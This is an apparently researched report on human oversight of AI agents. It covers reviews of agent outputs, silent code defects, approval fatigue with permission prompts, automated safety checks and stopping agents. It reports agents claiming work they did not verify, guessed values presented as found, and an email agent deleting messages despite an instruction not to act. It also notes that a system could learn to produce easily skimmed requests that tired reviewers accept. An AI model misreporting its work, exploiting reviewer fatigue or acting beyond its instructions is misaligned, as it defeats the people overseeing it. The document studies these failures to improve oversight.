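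One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe files and ten of twelve aquarium answers. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The aquarium error rate therefore measures how the person and the agent did together, not how many errors people overlooked.

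In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Some of the answers were hard to call right or wrong. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so they would have counted more errors under a stricter standard. An interface cannot flag all such choices as mistakes, because whether they are mistakes depends on what the user wants.

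### Showing the process or the requirements

The participants found the record of the agent's work long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short written account with underlined phrases the user could click to see the screenshots they were based on. The third, which the researchers called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

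The flowchart shows the agent's steps in order, so it is a process-based display. The specification is outcome-based because it shows what must be true of the result. The written account with its citations combines the two.

The aquarium question shows how they differ. Suppose, using invented prices, that an adult ticket costs $40, the two-year-old gets in free and the annual pass costs $250. The agent cannot find the price for a five-year-old and guesses $30. It calculates that four visits would cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440 and reports that the pass saves $190. If the child's ticket actually costs $20, the pass saves only $150. Each dollar of error in the guess changes the answer by four dollars, because the family would buy that ticket four times.

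- **Flowchart.** The boxes might read "open the aquarium's website", "find ticket prices", "find pass price", "multiply by four" and "subtract". All of these are sensible steps. To find the mistake, the user would have to click on the second box and notice that the screenshot has no price for a five-year-old.
- **Citations.** The text might give the cost of four visits as $440, based on tickets at $40 and $30. A user who clicked on "$30" would reach a page without that price, or a screenshot of the agent's own explanation. A user who did not click would see only a confident sum.
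- **Specification.** The requirement "find the ticket price for a five-year-old" would have no tick beside it. The list of assumptions might add that the family does not live in Washington State. The user would see both without opening a screenshot.

The specification works less well if the agent reports a guessed price as one it found. The researchers prepared all three displays by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met would still get a tick.

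They used different questions for the test. Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three answers with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong. The full record was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 min |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 min |
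| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 min |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process as it did". A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly. In the aquarium case, the flowchart would look the same whether the agent had found the child's price or made it up. A flowchart is better at showing that a step is missing. One participant noticed that an agent looking for hikes recommended by parents had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

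People also had trouble without the process. One participant said that in the specification the "context is very torn apart", and participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Reviewing with the specification also took longer than with the other two, and longer than the seven minutes or so that participants had estimated they would need to do the tasks themselves. Thinking aloud and filling in the answer form account for some of that time.

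The ranking of the displays is uncertain because each display was tested with different questions. One wrong answer shown with the flowchart was a link to a set of dog-genome files, while one shown with the specification was a list of gyms within five miles of a museum, which most people could check on a map. The scoring also differed between groups. Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the citation group but for only one in each of the other groups. The results for the specification and the flowchart differed by six judgements out of 23, which easier questions or the extra time could explain. The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are better evidence against relying on the process than the percentages are.

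### Faster checking without more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with one that reproduced the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half of the answers were wrong. Every question appeared with both interfaces, which removes the main weakness of the second study.

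The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, the measure used in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues. It is calculated as

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of 41 seconds is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the correction brings it to *g* = −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

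Over all the answers, people saved only about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). Their accuracy barely changed, going from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). The paper's averages also make it possible to work out how many errors people caught:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
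| Average confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The hit rate was 54% with both interfaces. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old interface.

The change in confidence is more troubling. With the old interface, people who had missed an error were less confident than people who had accepted a correct answer. That difference is useful because a reviewer who has doubts can look again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, the difference disappeared because confidence after a missed error rose by 1.2 points (*g* = 0.85). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused this rise, since they were based on the agent's own account of its work and were sometimes wrong.

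All these effects are estimated imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on errors that people found runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy may have improved a lot. The interval for confidence after a missed error starts at 0.01, just above zero, and each average is based on 11 judgements.

*HANSEL* found a similar pattern with a different design. Its interface picks out the live pages that an agent's answer depends on and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer themselves. Among those who succeeded, the average time was 168 seconds with an ordinary display and 130 with HANSEL. Confidence across all answers rose from 4.8 to 6.0 out of 7. Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL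 and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Recordings show that participants using the ordinary display often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which suggests where their time went. With HANSEL, half of the successful checks took place entirely inside the interface. That is more efficient if the evidence there is complete, but it also means less independent checking. Some participants confirmed only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not that it had carried them out correctly.

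In both experiments, people knew their job was to judge the answers, and they could redo the task themselves. Many did, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. At home, someone who has asked an agent to save them time is less likely to repeat its work. A good display might then help more than it did in these studies, or the user might rely on its ticks and highlights and skip the only checking they would have done.

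Neither display made it much easier to see what an agent had left out. In the third Magentic-UI study, one question was which of Apple's directors had not held a top executive post at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. A user can confirm from the record of the agent's work that the one name is right, but the record may contain nothing about the other two. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

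### Silent defects in code

Researchers can study such errors under better control in programming, where they can plant a known mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before submission. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

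Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and contained a silent defect in another. In the remaining task, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. One silent defect was in a function that added up gym members' charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task did not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

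Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost unrelated to success. Across the six tasks, average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 noticed that another function merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

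Because the range is so wide, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted, and a different six could have given a much higher or lower rate. The finding that people were about equally confident on easy and hard tasks does not depend on the average in the same way.

Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

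#### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues went through the participants' messages, tests and edits to see how far each attempt to check the code had got:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| They checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
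| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| They fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 attempts, so few failed because they did nothing. But 29 of the 43 failures came before participants had tested anything specific to the task. Many asked the agent to "check" its code or to handle unusual cases without specifying any. In the gym case, repeatedly running the supplied example would not reveal the defect, because the example did not test refunds properly.

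The boundaries between these stages are partly a matter of judgement. Two researchers who independently classified a sample of the material agreed on 75% of it.

Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference does not show that the others would have succeeded with five more minutes. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so these signals would be of little use for detecting inattentive reviewers.

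One of the participants' self-ratings, how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, gave some indication of whether they had fixed a defect. It averaged 4.1 out of 5 after they fixed one and 3.5 after they missed one. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. The rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people describe all their work as thorough. Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may give an interface more useful information than asking how sure they are.

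#### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure might make people check an agent's next piece of work more closely, but that a single success may be enough to undo this. Participants detected a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

That would fit what is known about complacency, but the evidence is thin. The 11 attempts came from six people, and the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.046), although it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The counts also add up to 13 detections in 35 attempts, or 37%, while the paper elsewhere gives 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 detections. A second detection in the smaller group would double its rate to 18%.

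Visible failures made no difference overall. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the failed checks in a round and 40% of those that came after. This comparison is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a failure before the second round.

Participants improved much more between rounds. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second their tests were more often relevant and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Learning that some of their approved work was wrong may have taught them where to look. Practice with the tasks may also have helped, and no group did both rounds without feedback for comparison. When participants missed a defect, they were about as confident after the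 feedback as before it.

### Designing a better review

These studies suggest that a display should not present the agent's claims about its work as if someone had verified them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that an interface search the log for the action that would support each claim. If the agent reports that all tests pass and the log contains no test run, the interface can mark the claim as unsupported. This would have exposed the false report in their example without the user having to read the log. It would not have exposed the gym defect, because in that case the checks had run and the code had passed them.

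For such cases, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what the passed checks establish and which requirements remain untested. In the gym task, the screen might show "refunds: not tested" beside the passing result. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 attempts and fixed it in 26 of those (74%). If a display provided such evidence in every attempt and people used it equally well, they would fix about 53 of the 71 defects instead of 28. This estimate is optimistic because the people who devised a good test themselves were probably also better at understanding its result. The study did not test such a display.

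If the same agent writes both the code and the list of untested requirements, a misunderstanding about refunds could affect both. A list based on the user's original request and written before the agent starts work would be somewhat safer. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions themselves, which would let them correct mistakes in the list.

Assumptions need a separate place on the screen, because a user can disagree with one even if the agent made no mistake. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked seeing them, and one suggested ordering them by importance. For a calculation, the interface could rank them by how much each one changes the answer. In the aquarium example, a one-dollar error in the adult price would change the saving by eight dollars, twice as much as the same error in the child's price.

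*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends arranging an agent's actions by goal and sub-goal instead of chronologically. Everything the agent did to find the child's ticket price, including its failed searches, would then be in one place. This resembles the specification display, with the agent's steps kept under each requirement. It might help people who lose track of the context, but the display in the third Magentic-UI study also linked requirements to the agent's steps, and it did not raise the hit rate.

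It is uncertain how well these results apply to current agents. The second Magentic-UI study used GPT-4o and the third GPT-5, and newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes those agents made, such as failing to scroll down a page. Between half and two-thirds of the tasks in these experiments involved an error, so participants had good reason to look for errors. Someone whose agent is wrong once in 50 tasks has less reason to look and may catch a smaller share of the errors. On the other hand, developers working on their own projects know the requirements better than participants who have just read them.

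The better displays also have to work without a researcher preparing them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their requirements and highlighted the screenshots by hand. HANSEL used a language model to choose its evidence, and in a test on 96 tasks it found 86% of the pages that mattered. If the page without a child's ticket price is among the 14% it missed, the user will see no sign that evidence is missing.

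## Approval prompts and why people stop reading them

An approval prompt lets a person refuse an agent's action before it happens, while someone who reviews the finished work may find damage that is already done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

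Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent proposes to run the tests, edit a file, install a package and run the tests again, waiting for approval each time. The developer reads the first few prompts, finds them harmless and approves them. By the thirtieth, they expect another harmless command and may approve it without reading. The thirty-first command might delete the wrong folder, but its prompt looks much like the others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

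### How repetition changes reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that reading everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

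About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. Checking selectively saves effort, but it only works if people notice that a request is risky or unexpected before they decide how carefully to read it. Someone who has stopped looking at the text of prompts will miss this.

Security researchers call this process habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Hospitals have a related problem with alerts in clinical software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on how workload and repeated alerts contribute to fatigue among clinicians. When a tired doctor dismisses an alert or a tired developer approves a command, they are choosing the easiest response, which lets them continue working.

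Approval prompts may be even easier to ignore than alarms. An alarm usually sounds because a measurement looks wrong, while Claude Code's original prompts appeared for whole classes of action, even when the particular command was ordinary. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A developer would then spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command. Skimming is understandable at those odds, although recovering from one deleted database could take far longer than three hours.

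Reviewers' habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general.

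Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because comments declined as approvals rose. But better code would also attract fewer comments and more approvals, and they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better agents don't fully explain it. Reviewers may also have learned, correctly, which parts of an agent's code they could trust.

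### What the prompt shows

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Written plans and previews of changes are more informative, but products mostly use them for approving whole plans and for file edits.

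*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt.

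Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make the consequences of an action clearer, including whether the user can reverse it. They also recommend distinguishing what an agent has permission to do from what the user intended. For instance, an agent asked to fix a test may propose an unrelated deletion because it has permission to delete files. In the survey, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task, and 69% said the same of deleting files.

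A better prompt might therefore list the files a command would delete, warn that no backup exists, and repeat the user's original request beside the list. That would give people the information they say they use. Salerno and colleagues did not test such a prompt, and a longer prompt could give people more to skim.

### The Claude Code experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In March, the company had reported 93%. Because an approval rate is a weak measure of review quality, Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure how often people caught them.

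The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it judges risky. It blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

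| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person is most useful as a second safeguard if they catch what the first one misses. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

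Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. That is a small gain for interrupting people throughout a session. But these testers reviewed everything, so the calculation does not show how well people would do if the check handled the routine commands and they saw only a few doubtful ones.

Detection also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, and a person who refused that share at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones. By that comparison, testers who had answered 50 or more prompts did little better than chance, although they and ordinary users are different groups.

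Fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the failures, however, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Some may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts. Others may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Shorter sessions would not solve any of these problems.

The decline may have more than one cause. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who approved prompts quickly also got through more of them, the group that had already seen 50 or more prompts would include more people who were careless from the start. Choosing the moment at random in advance would not fully solve this if some testers never reached 50 prompts.

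Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the automated check in the experiment. Without one, the hit rate is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would have a hit rate of 100%. The automated check is clearly not that strict in practice, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one blocked action. But this figure does not show how many of the blocked actions were safe.

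### Weaknesses of the comparison

Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since the automated check lets customers leave its models working for longer. The difference is probably too large for a modest bias in the analysis to explain. The choice of testers and commands is a greater concern.

The testers were working on code that was not theirs, in an environment where a mistake would do them little harm. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a deletion command and is more likely to recognise the folder it names. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, and they did not have the deadlines that developers have at work.

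An independent experiment found people much better at refusing unwanted actions (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately allowed 96 of 238 such actions, refusing about 60%. An automated reviewer in the same experiment blocked about 54%.

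Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts on familiar subject matter, and more than a third of the prompts concerned unwanted actions. They had also judged some examples beforehand, which may have alerted them to the kinds of action to look for. The two studies used different automated reviewers, and an action outside the user's request is not necessarily a dangerous command. Yan's result is compatible with Anthropic's, but it shows that people can achieve a hit rate above 13.6%.

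#### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm included deleting rows from a company's live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

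The automated check was still optional, and Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who chose the check may have had different projects, more experience or safer working environments. A model graded the sessions instead of people, and its grades may contain mistakes that affect one mode more than the other.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatically checked ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. Those rates are almost exactly like Anthropic's, even though the two modes in the example are equally safe. The real figures are consistent with a safety benefit, but they are much weaker evidence for one than the experiment is.

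In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about approval fatigue and wrote that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out, however, that the check had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, particularly about attacks by outsiders. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do serious harm.

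### How users loosened the settings

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those who had written a rule.

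Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. One click on that option can change the result of hundreds of later decisions, so the failure lasts longer than when someone approves a single command without reading it.

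These settings strengthen the case for an automated check, because for many users the realistic alternative is no review at all. They also mean that the 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users are still asked to approve.

### The change of default

Anthropic introduced the automated check in March 2026 as an option called auto mode. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would also start new sessions in auto mode from the following week.

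According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default, except in organisations that use the company's settings for American health-privacy law. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

The new default probably has the most effect on people who never change their settings. It gives some protection to people who had turned off all checks, if they accept it, but people who read every prompt lose the chance to refuse actions that the automated check allows. This second group may not be small, since 22% of people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

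Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. With auto mode as the default, users have to anticipate that a session may involve such a change and switch modes. An organisation could instead require manual approval for particular systems or commands.

### Asking less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts by limiting what an agent's actions can affect. For example, an agent with no access to personal files or the internet might run commands on a copy of a project without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

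The remaining prompts would also be more informative, because they would mostly concern actions that reach outside the sandbox. But the protection depends on setting the sandbox's boundaries correctly. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. If the agent needs the internet to install a package, the developer must either allow some network access or answer another prompt.

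Standing permissions can be narrower too. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company. Participants gave standing permission 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design, but each permission covered much less. People will still use "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, but the consequences are less serious under this design.

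Asking people to set their own rules beforehand worked less well in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action separately.

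The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically. People also spent time setting the rules, which offset the time they saved on prompts, so the total was not reliably lower. The experiment shows that reducing the number of prompts does not guarantee closer attention to those that remain. Because Yan compared complete designs, it cannot show why people with fewer prompts approved more of the unwanted actions.

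### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may be more likely to read a plan because it describes the work in terms of their goal and usually appears once, before they have built up a habit of approving steps.

The two rejection rates measure different decisions, however. A user who declines a plan selects "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many of these rejections are requests for improvements, such as another test or a different library, rather than attempts to stop something dangerous. The 39% figure suggests that people engage with plans, but it does not show that they would notice a harmful one.

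A plan also leaves out details that safety may depend on. A step such as "remove old build files" may be sensible even if the command that carries it out targets the wrong folder. Agents can abandon their plans too, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found when they compared summaries with logs. In Claude Code, a user approving a plan can choose to continue in auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing they review before the work is finished.

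Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions in batches, after the agent has completed a logical unit of work. A developer could then check whether all the edits for one feature fit together, which is difficult when each edit arrives in a separate prompt. Batch review suits changes that the developer can easily undo, but it would come too late for a payment or an email that the agent had already sent.

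Refusing a command also doesn't always make clear what the user objects to. If a developer refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may try to delete the same files another way. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. The developer could then rule out deletion once instead of refusing several versions of it.

### Giving reasons before approving

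Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that working with AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. Among other remedies, they propose "reasoning probes", short questions that a person answers before approving a consequential action, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" and "what evidence would change your mind?"

Suppose an agent asks to delete a database table, and the developer writes that they assume it is in the test database. Writing this may prompt them to check which database the command names. If something goes wrong, the organisation also has a record of what the developer believed, which a click on "approve" would not provide.

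Mitchell and colleagues propose this but do not test it. It is a form of cognitive forcing, like the enforced wait in the meal experiment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that asking people to give reasons has also reduced over-reliance. Much of the research on cognitive forcing studied single recommendations, so it is uncertain how well the effect would last through months of work with an agent.

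The questions would have to be rare. If each took 20 seconds to answer, a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend more than half an hour on them and would probably start typing "looks fine". Asking at only one prompt in 50 would take less than a minute a day, but a rule or an automated check would have to select the right prompts. In the Claude Code experiment, asking for reasons only when the check objected would have missed the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

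Mitchell and colleagues do not expect any one measure to be enough. They also propose automatic checks for matters that need no human judgement, enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. These measures address different problems. A break may restore the attention of a developer who has answered 50 prompts, but it will not teach them to recognise a dangerous command. The fall from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions is at most evidence of declining attention, and does not show whether people lose skills over months or years.

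They also propose planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A company could do the same with permission prompts by changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic's vendor did. Running this test with the company's own developers on their own projects would answer the main objection to Anthropic's experiment. It could also show whether people catch more errors when they see fewer prompts or have to give reasons.

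Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers might use the results to judge employees instead of to improve the interface. Developers who expected to be punished for missing a planted command might also refuse safe commands more often, so a company would need to record those refusals too.

Developers who use approvals to train or evaluate agents also take a risk if they don't measure the quality of those approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed requests that tired people accept. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that, when setting permissions, a tool should not treat repeated approvals of the same kind of action as a lasting preference, because the user may have been too tired to object.

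## Stopping, correcting and undoing what an agent does

A user who notices an error may still fail to correct it. In the first Magentic-UI study, none of the three participants who spotted the guessed aquarium price got the right answer.

For a correction to work, the user has to notice the problem in time and have a suitable control within reach. The command then has to take effect, and the user has to be able to see the resulting state of the agent and its work. If the agent has already done damage, someone also needs a way to reverse it.

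The first three conditions determine how much an agent does before it stops. If it makes *r* unwanted changes a second, the total is

*N* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃),

where *t*₁ is the time the user takes to notice, *t*₂ the time they take to reach a control, and *t*₃ the time the command takes to work. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. The user notices after 20 seconds, needs a minute to get to the computer, and waits another 10 seconds for the agent to stop. By then it has deleted 180 emails. A stop button on the user's phone that cut the minute to five seconds would reduce the loss to 70. If the email program keeps deleted messages for a while, the lasting loss could be zero. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

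### Editing the plan and taking over the browser

Editing the plan is the easiest way to correct an agent, because the agent has not done anything yet. But agents do not always follow the edited plan, so the system has to compare the agent's actions with the plan while the agent works, and pause when they differ.

Changing a plan halfway through is harder. If the user in the museum example changes the date after the agent has filled in the form, the agent has to check the opening hours and choose a time slot again, but it can keep the number of tickets. To do this, the system needs a record of which results depend on the date. Without one, the agent must start again or risk using out-of-date information.

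Taking over the browser makes sense when the user can fix something faster than they can explain it. The system has to pause the agent so that the user and the agent do not click at the same time, and give the user the same session, with its login, basket and half-completed form. When the user hands back control, the agent has to read the page again. Otherwise, if the user has added a missing item to a pizza order by hand, an agent that was about to add it might order it twice. The user cannot take over the browser when the agent works without a web page, for example when it deletes emails by sending commands directly to the mail service.

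### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw while it was sorting her email. People run OpenClaw on their own computers to manage things like email and calendars. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting them anyway. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. In a screenshot described in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

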